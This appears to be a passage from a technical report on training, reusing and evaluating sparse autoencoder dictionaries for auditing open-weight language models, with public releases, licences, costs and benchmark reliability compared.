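Memory limits the size of a dictionary, and training software normally uses 32 bits for every number. *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, by chanind-goodfire at the interpretability company Goodfire, compares this full precision with ten ways of using fewer bits, on one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B. The SAEs in the main comparison had 32,768 features and were trained on 500 million tokens.

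Neither halving the precision of the weights nor doing the multiplications in 8 bits did measurable harm. The optimizer, which sets how far each parameter moves during training, keeps two running averages per parameter, one of the recent corrections and one of their squares. Storing these averages in 16 bits still worked well, but storing them in 8 bits damaged the dictionary in a way that the standard tests did not detect. On 113 tasks that tested whether a few features could identify a concept, the 8-bit SAEs for Gemma lost 0.0027 points out of 1, less than the difference between two full-precision runs with different random seeds.

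The damage showed up on tokens with very large activations. Gemma's activations at the start of a text are about 14 times as large as usual, and all the training runs left them out. When chanind-goodfire tested the SAEs on these tokens, the reconstruction error with 8-bit averages was 23 times the full-precision error for Gemma and about 6 times for Qwen. Unfamiliar tokens with small activations did not cause this problem.

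Stochastic rounding removes most of the error that ordinary rounding introduces. Ordinary rounding turns 3.2 into 3 every time, so a long series of small changes can vanish. Stochastic rounding turns it into 3 four times out of five and into 4 otherwise, so the result is right on average. This cut the error from 23 times that of full precision to about twice, took no extra memory and made each step about 1.6% slower. 8-bit averages cause a further problem in SAEs that learn a separate activation threshold for each feature. One such SAE settled at 70 active features per token when it should have settled at 17. Keeping full-precision averages for the thresholds alone largely prevented this, though that result comes from one short run.

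Training at reduced precision cut memory use from 50 to 22 gibibytes for an SAE with 262,144 features, and each step took 29% less time. A second technique, which recalculates large intermediate results in blocks instead of storing them, halves memory use again but makes steps 30 to 40% slower. With both techniques, an SAE with 1,048,576 features was trained on one 80-gigabyte H100 that also held Gemma. An SAE of that size does not fit at full precision.

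This million-feature run lasted only 200 steps, fewer than a million tokens, so it shows that the SAE fits in memory but does not measure its quality. chanind-goodfire measured quality only up to 524,288 features. At the speed of the test run, training on 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours and cost $53.

### Sharing work between layers and features

Neighbouring layers of a transformer have similar residual streams, because each layer only adds to what it receives. In *Group-SAE*, Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024) used this similarity to train one SAE for several layers. They measured the angle between the activations of every pair of layers, merged the most similar layers into groups, and trained each group's SAE on activations drawn at random from its layers. They used the fewest groups for which the largest angle within each group, averaged across groups, stayed below a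 threshold beyond which quality fell faster.

Sharing SAEs between layers saved between 43% and 54% of the computing on three Pythia models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. For the middle-sized model, nine SAEs replaced 23. The share of variance that the SAEs failed to reconstruct rose by about 0.015. Training a smaller SAE for every layer with the same total computing gave worse results on all three models, so an auditor with a fixed computing budget gets better results by sharing SAEs. Automatic labels were about as accurate as for separate SAEs, although Ghilardi and colleagues checked only 64 features in each. Sharing also reduces the number of labels an auditor has to buy.

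A shared SAE is less useful for finding where in the model something happens. A feature usually peaks at one layer and spreads to its neighbours, so the auditor has to compare its strength across the layers of the group. The auditor can instead train a full SAE on one layer and use it as the starting point for the next. Ghilardi and colleagues found in earlier work that this transfer works both up and down the model, but that an SAE reconstructs activations less well the farther a layer is from the one it was trained on.

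Dividing a single dictionary into parts can also speed up training. A routed dictionary splits its features into blocks and uses a small router to pick one block for each activation, as a mixture-of-experts model does with its parameters. Training one with 24,576 features in 32 blocks on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model, was about ten times as fast as training an ordinary dictionary on the same 16-gigabyte GPU. More than 30% of the features were dead until an added penalty stopped the router from leaving most blocks unused. A concept that matters in many contexts may also need a copy in several blocks, and each copy needs a label.

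A factorized dictionary replaces the encoder's large weight matrix with the product of two smaller ones. For Gemma 2 2B, mapping an activation's 2,304 entries to 256 numbers and then to 16,384 features takes about an eighth as many parameters as the full encoder. However, the features then depend on only 256 combinations of the original entries, so the encoder cannot detect differences between activations that leave all 256 unchanged.

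### Reusing a dictionary on a changed model

The cheapest option is to reuse a dictionary that somebody has already trained. But most public dictionaries were made for one version of a model, and an auditor may want to inspect another. Companies train a base model further to produce the chat model that people use, and other developers then adapt or compress it.

In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the base and chat versions of three models and swapped them. For Mistral-7B and the smallest Qwen 1.5 model, the base model's SAE preserved the chat model's predictions almost as well as the chat model's own SAE did. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) got a similar result for Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs that Google had trained on the base model. Replacing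 the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.863 in the base model and by 0.886 in the chat model.

Dictionary transfer between the base and chat versions failed for the first generation of Gemma. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the two versions' weights. An auditor who has downloaded both can measure that difference before relying on one version's dictionary to study the other.

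Transfer also failed on fewer than 1% of tokens, mostly text-start markers and line breaks, whose activations are abnormally large. Kissane and colleagues left these tokens out of their main tests. They then trained the Mistral base SAE on the chat model's activations for another 5 million tokens. With the large activations included, it matched an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, 160 times as much data. They did not check whether the retrained features were as easy to interpret.

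These results mostly concern ordinary web text. On about 50 answers that the Mistral chat model wrote to instructions, both SAEs did worse than on web text but performed about equally. Average reconstruction is also a weak test for an audit, because an auditor may be looking for behaviour that the later training added. If that behaviour is rare, an SAE trained on the base model could have no feature for it and still score well.

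Compression has a milder effect, at least when done by pruning, which sets the less important weights to zero. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights in the main parts of GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. On the attention output of one Gemma layer, the original dictionary scored 0.852 for preserving the pruned model's predictions, while a new one trained on the pruned model scored 0.824. Pruning a quarter of the original dictionary gave 0.821. An auditor who already has the original dictionary therefore gains little by replacing or pruning it. These experiments do not cover quantization, the method Moonshot used to shrink Kimi K3, which stores each weight in fewer bits.

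Retraining a dictionary on specialist text can help even if the model has not changed. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 2 2B to tell AI-written text from human writing. They fed features from Google's dictionaries into a simple classifier, using the dictionaries first as released and then after further training on the kind of text the classifier would judge. With all features available, retraining raised the share of AI texts caught in one unfamiliar test set from 82% to 89%, at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of human texts. The gain was larger, from 61% to 89%, when they kept only the features whose labels accurately predicted their activity, which are the ones an auditor could explain to someone else.

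Dugan and colleagues also trained Gemma itself to detect AI text, then retrained the dictionaries on the changed model. On familiar kinds of text, a classifier built on the retrained dictionaries' features scored 99.5 out of 100, against 99.8 for the detector. On the unfamiliar test set, the scores fell to 83.1 and 85.6. They did not try the original dictionaries on the changed model, so the experiment does not show how much of the classifier's performance came from retraining them.

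### Savings and losses compared

The savings from different methods do not simply multiply, because several methods cut the same expense. Reusing activations, for example, saves little GPU time if running the model is already a small part of the cost. An asterisk marks results shown only on models with 3 billion parameters or fewer. No test used a model with more than 8 billion.

| Method | Saving | Loss found | Largest model tested |
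|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse stored activations | 8 to 64 times less storage | Up to 0.005 of explained variance; rare features may be missing | 8 billion |
| Train on 50 million activations instead of 500 million | 10 times less training data | Similar scores, but only 15–47% of features match | 8 billion |
| 16-bit weights, 8-bit optimizer averages, stochastic rounding | About half the memory | None on standard tests; about twice the error on very large activations | 3 billion* |
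| One SAE per group of layers | 43–54% of computing | About 0.015 more variance not rebuilt | 1 billion* |
| Routed dictionary | About 10 times faster training | Many dead features without an added penalty | GPT-2 small* |
| Base model's dictionary on chat model | All of the training | Small on web text; fails on very large activations and on the first Gemma | 7 billion |
| The same, retrained on 5 million tokens | 160 times less training data | Little in reconstruction; interpretability unchecked | 7 billion |
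| Original dictionary on pruned model | All of the training | Slight | 2 billion* |
| Released dictionary retrained on specialist text | Training from scratch | None found; detection improved | 2 billion* |

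## Which models already have public dictionaries, and who made them?

Auditors can often download a dictionary for a model with up to about 35 billion parameters. Very few dictionaries exist for larger models, and the main ones cover a single layer. Google and Alibaba made the two broadest suites, each for its own models. University groups, start-ups and individual researchers made most of the rest.

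### The main releases

Google released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 for all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every layer has SAEs and transcoders in two sizes, and four layers of each model have a wider choice, with up to a million features. McDougall and colleagues first trained them on the base models, using the same kind of text Google used to train Gemma 3. They then continued training them on the chat models, using Gemma's own answers to prompts from two public collections of conversations. Because each chat dictionary started as a copy of a base dictionary, an auditor can look up the same feature before and after chat training. Google also included some dictionaries that differ only in their random starting values, so an auditor can check, without training anything, whether a feature appears in more than one of them.

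Alibaba's Qwen team describes a similar suite in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). The suite has 544 SAEs in 14 groups, covering seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Each group covers the residual stream at every layer of one model. The team trained the SAEs on in-house pretraining data. Six of the models are base models, and the seventh is the chat version of Qwen3.5-27B.

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, a second Alibaba team (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models. The team trained the SAEs on FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages. For the largest model, Qwen3-8B, the SAEs cover only the first nine of 36 layers. In June 2026 the team promised to release the weights and code in the coming months.

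Goodfire, the interpretability company, has published dictionaries for larger models than either Google or Alibaba. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (January 2025) provides a dictionary for one layer of each model. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* (2025) provides two dictionaries for DeepSeek-R1, one trained on a mixture of reasoning problems and one on mathematics. Few researchers can run R1, so Goodfire also published a database of the passages that activate each feature most strongly. Anyone with a laptop can read those passages, but testing a feature's label on new text requires running R1.

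| Release | Models | Layers | Features per dictionary | Version | Training text | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 (Google) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | All | 16K and 256K; up to 1M at four layers | Base and chat | Same kind as Gemma 3's own; public prompts for chat | CC-BY-4.0 |
| *Qwen-Scope* (Alibaba) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | All | 32K to 128K | Six base, one chat | In-house pretraining data | Alibaba's own, with limits on use |
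| Llama Scope (Fudan University and others) | Llama 3.1 8B | All | 32K and 128K | Base | SlimPajama (public) | Open-source |
| Goodfire, Llama | Llama 3.3 70B | Layer 50 | Not announced | Chat | Probably public chat logs | Open-source |
| Goodfire, R1 | DeepSeek-R1, 671B | Layer 37 | Not announced | Reasoning | Public reasoning and mathematics problems | Open-source |

Smaller releases cover some of the remaining models. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has published SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. Google's documentation for the suites that Lieberum and colleagues began covers only Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. *Gemma 4 SAEs*, by the researcher David Chanin, provides dictionaries for Gemma 4, including one with 131,000 features for a middle layer of the 31-billion-parameter model. Chanin has also released SAEs for Qwen3.5 and the smaller Olmo 3 model from the Allen Institute for AI. Neuronpedia's *Olmo-3-1125-32B*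 page lists an SAE by Bartosz Cywinski for the larger Olmo 3 model. Andy Arditi has released SAEs for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

These releases vary a lot in scope, and some suit only one purpose. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model than Alibaba's suite does. But its maker trained it only on programming text, as part of a project to make the model write code faster, so an auditor looking for political slant would probably find little of use in it.

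### Checking a dictionary that the developer made

Alibaba chose the text, layers and settings for Qwen-Scope, and outsiders cannot repeat the training without the text. This doesn't matter for some findings. If an auditor strengthens a Qwen-Scope feature and the model starts to recite government positions, that is a fact about the model, and anyone with the weights can repeat the experiment. The auditor can also relabel the features using passages they choose.

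Failing to find a feature is much harder to interpret than finding one. Suppose no feature in Qwen-Scope responds specifically to the Tiananmen protests. The subject may have been rare in Alibaba's training text, or the SAE may have spread it over several more general features. Someone could also have deleted the feature before the release. There is no evidence that Alibaba did this, but average scores would not reveal that a few features were missing.

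The auditor can test for an omission by comparing the dictionary's reconstruction error on passages about the Tiananmen protests with its error on similar passages about protests elsewhere. A clearly larger error on the Tiananmen passages would suggest that the dictionary is missing something the model represents. Equal errors would be weaker evidence that nothing is missing, because several general features can together rebuild an activation even if none is specific to the subject.

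To settle the matter, the auditor would have to train another dictionary on text that includes the subject. This costs little for models of this size, and outsiders have done it with standard tools. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports SAEs for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, trained using the open library sparsify with its default settings on a public text sample that EleutherAI distributes. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) took about four hours to make, including collecting the activations.

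Public text is not necessarily better for this purpose. FineWeb-Edu is in English, so a dictionary trained on it could easily have fewer features for Chinese politics than one trained on Alibaba's private data, which presumably contains a lot of Chinese. A mismatch between the two dictionaries would not prove tampering, because even SAEs trained on the same text differ.

The emphasis on base models is a separate problem. According to Qwen's model card, it is reasonable in most situations to use base-model SAEs on later versions of a model. This is riskier in a censorship audit, because Alibaba may have introduced the refusals during chat training. An auditor can partly gauge the risk by checking how well the dictionary reconstructs activations from the chat model's refusals. For Qwen3.5-27B, the auditor can use the chat dictionary instead.

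The Qwen team also excluded extremely large activations when training its dictionaries. Most of these came from the first token of a text in two of the Qwen3 models. An auditor should therefore expect the dictionaries to reconstruct such activations poorly, and should ignore features that seem to respond to the start of every document.

The same doubts about choice of text apply to Google's suite, but McDougall and colleagues took their chat prompts from public collections. An outsider could generate Gemma's answers to those prompts and train a comparable dictionary for the chat model. It would not be an exact copy, because the released dictionary started from a dictionary trained on Google's private text.

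### Shared software and computers

SAELens, an open-source library, can load many public dictionaries by name in a few lines of code, so an auditor doesn't have to write new code for each maker's file format. For example, SAELens' *qwen3.5-27b* page lists Qwen-Scope's dictionaries for that model, with 81,920 features at each layer. SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders* explains that the library can also train new dictionaries in several designs. The library saves the training settings in a file that makers can publish with the dictionary, so another team can repeat the run if the training text is public.

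Neuronpedia is a website for browsing dictionaries without downloading them. It was created by Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer. Its search covers more than 50 million features and other directions. A feature's page shows the passages that activate it most strongly and often a label. For some models, visitors can also steer the model or enter their own text to see which features activate, which lets an auditor test a label against passages that almost fit it. Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page offered only browsing in 2026, so an auditor would have to run the Qwen models elsewhere for that test.

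The passages on a feature's page come from a limited sample of text. For the Gemma 4 31B dictionary, Neuronpedia used 16,384 extracts of 128 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens. A rare subject may not appear in the sample, so its feature could look inactive or get a label based on weaker, less relevant passages, even if the SAE had learned it properly from a larger body of text.

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research computing project, hosts large models on shared GPUs. Researchers can use them for free, according to NDIF's *Get Started* page. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system works. A researcher uses a library called NNsight to write a short program specifying which activations to read or change. The library sends the program from the researcher's computer to NDIF, which runs it on the hosted model and returns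 the results.

NDIF's featured models include Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights would need eleven 80-gigabyte GPUs to hold at two bytes per parameter. Neuronpedia lists no dictionary for that model, so an auditor would have to record activations through NDIF and train a dictionary on them. NDIF decides which models to host, so an auditor studying a model it doesn't offer has to find GPUs elsewhere.

Auditors who use these services don't need the developer's tools, but they still depend partly on industry money. Neuronpedia's funders include Anthropic, which competes with several of the companies whose models appear on the site. Goodfire's dictionaries support its commercial products. NDIF is supported by the US National Science Foundation, which has no models to sell but is part of a government with its own interest in how Chinese models perform. Funders' interests can affect which models get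 dictionaries. According to Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, the site's code has been open since March 2025, so another group could run a copy if the funding ended.

### Licence terms

An auditor needs to check the dictionary's licence as well as the model's. Google published Gemma Scope 2 under the CC-BY-4.0 licence, which lets anyone use, adapt and share the dictionaries if they credit Google. Goodfire calls its dictionaries open-source, but its announcements do not name a licence.

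Qwen-Scope's terms are more restrictive. Alibaba released the Qwen3 models under a standard open-source licence, but the dictionaries have their own licence, and the model cards add a warning. Qwen prohibits using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for purposes other than scientific research. It also prohibits using them to produce or spread harmful information that violates "public order, good morals, and socialist core values". Anyone who breaks these rules automatically loses permission to use the dictionaries, and the project's owner has the final say on what the rules mean.

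A censorship audit could easily go against Qwen-Scope's warning. The obvious experiment is to weaken a suspected censorship feature and publish what the model then writes about Tiananmen. Alibaba could decide that the text violates socialist core values, or that an inspection for a regulator is not scientific research. It is unclear whether a court would enforce the warning, and no case has tested it. But a university's lawyers might advise against relying on Qwen-Scope. An auditor could avoid the warning by training a separate dictionary on Qwen3.

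Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, the model on which Kimi K3.1 Pro builds, could affect shared hosting. The newsletter Interconnected reports that companies and researchers should be able to use K3 internally without paying, but need an agreement with Moonshot to sell it as a service. An auditor with enough GPUs can therefore inspect K3 themselves, but most would need someone else to host it. A free service such as NDIF would probably not count as selling the model, but a company that charged auditors for access to K3's activations might need Moonshot's agreement, in which case its customers would depend indirectly on the developer's permission even though the weights are public.

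### The largest models

In autumn 2026, Neuronpedia's catalogue listed no dictionaries for models from Moonshot, Mistral or Amazon. The catalogue predates the strongest open-weight models of late 2026, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, Mistral's Large 4 and Amazon's Ergo, and someone may have published a dictionary for one of them elsewhere. The catalogue includes DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has about 280 billion parameters, but *DeepSeek-V4-Flash — early-lens & J-lens artifacts* provides a Jacobian lens, another kind of tool for reading activations, rather than a dictionary.

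Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 80 times as many parameters as the largest model in Qwen-Scope and 100 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model. DeepSeek-R1 is closer in size, at about a quarter of K3.1 Pro, but it came out 21 months earlier, in January 2025, and Goodfire's SAEs for it cover one layer. Dictionaries for small models are more up to date, with community ones available for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8.

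The gap exists even though it is technically possible to train an SAE on a trillion-parameter model. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes one for Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model of that size. Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for running large models quickly, to save the residual stream at one layer as the model read prepared text. A server with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens per second. At that speed, ten servers can record activations for 3 billion tokens in six hours, which would cost about $1,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. The activations took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Goodfire used features from the SAE to steer the model's reasoning. It did not announce a public release, and its page of downloadable models had nothing for Kimi in mid-2026.

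## How do cheap dictionaries compare with those built inside the laboratories?

On standard tests, dictionaries that outsiders trained on 50 million tokens score about as well as those Google trained on 8 billion tokens for the same small model. A bigger budget lowers the reconstruction error and adds features for rarer concepts, but each increase helps much less than the last. Dictionaries have several serious weaknesses at any budget. If an auditor already knows what to look for, simpler methods usually beat even a laboratory's dictionary.

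### What the scores measure

Researchers usually report the reconstruction error as a ratio. They divide the dictionary's average squared error by the error from guessing the average activation every time, so 0 means perfect reconstruction and 1 means the dictionary does no better than that guess. Explained variance is 1 minus this ratio. A low error is desirable, but because it is an average, an auditor can't tell from it which concepts are missing.

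Loss recovered measures how well the model still predicts text from the rebuilt activations. A score of 100% means it predicts as well as it does with the real activations, and 0% means it predicts as badly as it does with the activations set to zero. Zeroing does so much damage that even a poor dictionary can score well, so a high score should not reassure an auditor. *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that an SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss, yet with the rebuilt activations GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) recovered 98.3% of the loss but explained only 77.6% of the variance.

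*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) measured label accuracy by giving a language model only a feature's label and having it sort 50 passages that activated the feature from 50 that did not. Auditors need accurate labels because they will quote them in their findings, but a label that is too broad can still score well. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that responded to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet a label covering every use of "stop" scored well on an earlier version of the test. Average scores can also mislead because, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out, a few features may be active very often and make little sense, yet count no more than features that hardly ever activate.

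Two other measures test whether features are useful. Detection tests check how well one feature, or a handful, can identify texts with a given property, such as positive reviews. Editing tests check whether changing features alters one fact without altering others. For example, an edit might make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French. These measures are closest to an auditor's work, which involves finding a concept and testing whether it affects the output, but the concepts they use are mostly common and easy to name. *SAEBench* (2025) combines most of these measures with one for absorption.

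### What a larger budget buys

The best-documented dictionaries from OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and both are for models whose weights outsiders cannot download. OpenAI trained 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations. Anthropic trained 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, but according to Gao and colleagues, only 12 million of them activated in a check of 10 million tokens. OpenAI's methods for preventing such dead features left only 7% of its dictionary unused, so it had more working features than Anthropic's despite being smaller. Both companies may have built larger dictionaries since.

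| Dictionary | Year | Model | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | GPT-4 | 16 million, about 15 million in use |
| Anthropic | 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | 34 million, 12 million in use |
| Gemma Scope 2 (Google) | 2025 | Gemma 3 | Up to 1 million |
| Qwen-Scope (Alibaba) | 2026 | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Up to 128,000 |

Gao and colleagues also measured how the reconstruction error falls as the budget grows. For GPT-4 they found

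error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^(−0.084)

where C is the computing used to train the SAE, as a fraction of the computing used for GPT-4's pretraining, its initial training on text. At C = 10⁻⁷ the error is about 0.31, and at C = 10⁻⁵ it is about 0.24. A hundredfold increase in spending therefore removes less than a quarter of the error. The first term, 0.09, does not shrink at all, perhaps because some of the activation is noise that no dictionary could describe compactly. Halving the rest takes about 3,800 times as much computing. If the formula held far beyond the range of the experiments, an SAE that cost as much to train as GPT-4 itself would still have an error of about 0.15.

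The law that Koriagin and colleagues fitted to Llama 3.1 8B flattens in a similar way. It predicts that going from 16,000 to 128,000 features raises explained variance by only about 0.05.

Reconstruction error probably understates the benefit of spending more, though. Gao and colleagues found that larger dictionaries were also generally better at detecting 61 known properties of text, and had features that were easier to describe with simple patterns. Large dictionaries also tend to include rarer concepts, which hardly affect the average error. Within the GPT-4 family, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, so a dictionary size that is adequate for an 8-billion-parameter model may be too small for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

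### Two dictionaries for one model

The fairest comparison would test an outsider's dictionary and a laboratory's on the same layer of the same model. Two studies from October 2026 make this comparison for Gemma 2 2B, using Google's original Gemma Scope dictionaries.

*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) introduces a new design called BeFOND and compares it with existing ones, using dictionaries of up to 524,288 features. Google trained its dictionary of that size on 8 billion tokens, 160 times the 50 million used for the others. On both detection and editing, an existing design trained on 50 million tokens roughly equalled Google's dictionary, and BeFOND scored higher. On detection with a single feature, Google's dictionary and an existing design called Matryoshka BatchTopK both scored 0.774, and BeFOND scored 0.789. On editing, Google's scored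 0.756, a simpler existing design scored 0.748, and BeFOND scored 0.827.

*Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026), a study from the University of California, Santa Barbara, describes SAEs trained on only 28.7 million tokens. These SAEs beat the available alternatives, including Google's, on the detection tests in SAEBench, but the gains were marginal on a second set of detection tests.

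Some of the advantage comes from two years of better designs, which Google could also use. BeFOND works out the active features in repeated steps, which takes more computing per token, so the saving in money is smaller than the saving in tokens. In both studies, the researchers who proposed the new design also ran the comparison. Ghosh and colleagues found that a small token budget changes which features an SAE learns, even when its scores don't fall, and that applies here too.

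No published study appears to have given auditors both an outsider's dictionary and a laboratory's dictionary for the same model and compared the auditors' findings. The two suites for Qwen3 could not provide this comparison, because teams at Alibaba made both. Outsiders cannot make the comparison for GPT-4 or Claude.

### Missing and unstable features

When a dictionary grows, a broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. An auditor who finds a feature for protests in a small dictionary might find separate features for strikes, marches and riots in a larger one. Splitting is mainly an inconvenience, since the auditor has to find all the narrow features.

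Absorption is worse because it leaves gaps in features that seem sound, as when a feature for Asia fails to respond to India. The sparsity penalty is lower when one feature is active than when two are, so a feature for India can come to include the information about Asia, and the Asia feature then doesn't activate. Similarly, a feature for criticism of the Chinese government could respond to every example an auditor tries except those about Tiananmen, if a specific Tiananmen feature had absorbed them.

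Spending more does not fix absorption, which often got worse with more training data in Ghosh and colleagues' experiments. A better design can help. Smith and colleagues credit Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, with substantial progress. Outsiders can use that design as easily as laboratories can.

Dictionaries also differ from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They matched features by both encoder and decoder directions, as Ghosh and colleagues did. Paired SAEs shared 30% of their 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B and 42% of their 32,768 features for Pythia-160M. Among nine SAEs trained for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other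 eight. Many of these had accurate labels, so a single run misses concepts that an auditor could have understood.

Larger dictionaries are usually less repeatable. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of features with a match fell from 92% in dictionaries of 512 features to 55% in dictionaries of 32,768, although the larger ones also had more features active at once. If the trend continues, dictionaries with millions of features could be less repeatable than cheap ones. Longer training, however, increases the overlap between dictionaries. Repeatability is hard to check in Google's original Gemma Scope because Google started every SAE in it from the same random seed.

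In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and looked for each feature in the other runs. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because the SAEs were smaller and the test compared only decoder directions.

Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them harmed reconstruction and prediction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many. As a group, the unstable features covered much the same part of the activation space in each run, so the SAEs seem to have split the same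 information into different features.

An auditor can therefore have more confidence in a feature that is common and has a meaningful label than in a rare one. GPT-5 could tell stable features from unstable ones with 88% accuracy using only their labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, finds that often fewer than half of features persist across seeds and recommends reporting their stability alongside the reconstruction error. Retraining an SAE for a small model costs a few dollars, so an outsider can easily check stability.

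Some errors come from the encoder, like the missed "sport" in the earlier example of a government paying for a stadium. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2025) proved that a standard encoder, the kind Google's dictionaries use, cannot always find the right set of features, even when a better method can. In the paper's experiments, more elaborate encoders gave much better results for little extra computing, so better design can reduce this weakness too without a laboratory's budget.

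### How well random dictionaries score

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether a dictionary needs to find the right features to score well. They built artificial activations, each with 100 entries, from 3,200 known directions, about 20 of which were active at a time. They then trained four SAE designs on them, giving each design the correct number of features.

When all the directions were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the directions; one found 3 out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients, found 99.9%. Korznikov and colleagues then made some directions much rarer than others, as in real language. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three found only 7–9% of the directions and TopK found 43%. Nearly all the directions they found were the most common ones.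 Real activations may have a different structure, but the experiment shows that a dictionary can reconstruct activations fairly well and still be mostly wrong.

Nobody knows the right features for real activations, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with partly random ones. They used Gemma 2 2B, 73,728 features and 500 million tokens. One version kept its random decoder directions throughout training, and another kept its random encoder. In a third, the decoder directions could move at most about 37 degrees from where they started.

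The third version did nearly as well as ordinary training. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE, its label accuracy was 0.88 compared with 0.90, and it was at least as good at editing. But it was not very random, because a direction that can turn by 37 degrees can still learn a lot in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost at right angles. The two stricter versions explained only about 60% of the variance and scored 0.57–0.63 on editing, compared with 0.72–0.74 for ordinary SAEs. However, the version with fixed decoder directions scored 0.70 on single-feature detection, the same as an ordinary SAE. With so many features to choose from, some will match a common concept by chance.

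*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* describes a harsher test that uses an entirely random dictionary, adjusted only to have a realistic number of active features. This dictionary did clearly worse than Google's on all six tests, so the tests do detect the effect of training. But it still scored 0.744 on detection, so scores of 0.77 or 0.79 on such tests are less impressive than they look. A second experiment shuffled the decoder directions of Google's dictionary, which makes it useless for steering. Label accuracy and detection did not change, because those tests use only the encoder. An auditor who plans to steer should also look at editing scores.

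In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the dictionary. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, both as released and with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then labelled 100 features from each SAE and tested the labels. In the largest model, the labels were about as accurate with random weights as with trained ones, though the gap was wider in the smallest models. Accuracy fell almost to chance when each token got a new random vector every time it appeared. Even a network that has learned nothing can pass regularities in the text on to the SAE.

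Features from models with random weights mostly responded to one token or a few, while those from the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of features for abstract concepts. An auditor can test for this difference by rewording a passage without changing its idea and checking whether the feature still responds. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

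### Tracing effects from layer to layer

Researchers can draw an attribution graph to see how features work together, for instance whether a feature for a sensitive topic activates one for refusal. The graph maps how strongly each feature in one layer affects each feature in a later one. Researchers usually measure how a small change to one feature would alter the others, then assume that larger changes have proportional effects and that the same features stay active.

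Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, found that this second assumption usually fails for TopK SAEs. These SAEs keep only the highest-scoring features, and many others fall just short of the cutoff. Li tested five public pairs of SAEs for neighbouring layers of small Pythia models, setting one feature to zero at a time. In 74–89% of cases, at least one feature in the next layer switched on or off.

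Li scored the graph's predictions so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than predicting no change. For one pair, recalculating which features would be active cut the median error from 0.739 to 0.121. But when Li used the predicted coefficients to predict how the model's choice of verb form would change, the corrected ones had an average error of 0.285, compared with 0.146 for the originals and 0.237 for predicting no change. The corrected coefficients did worse, even though they described the features more accurately, because they left out a change in the reconstruction error that largely cancelled the jumps in the coefficients.

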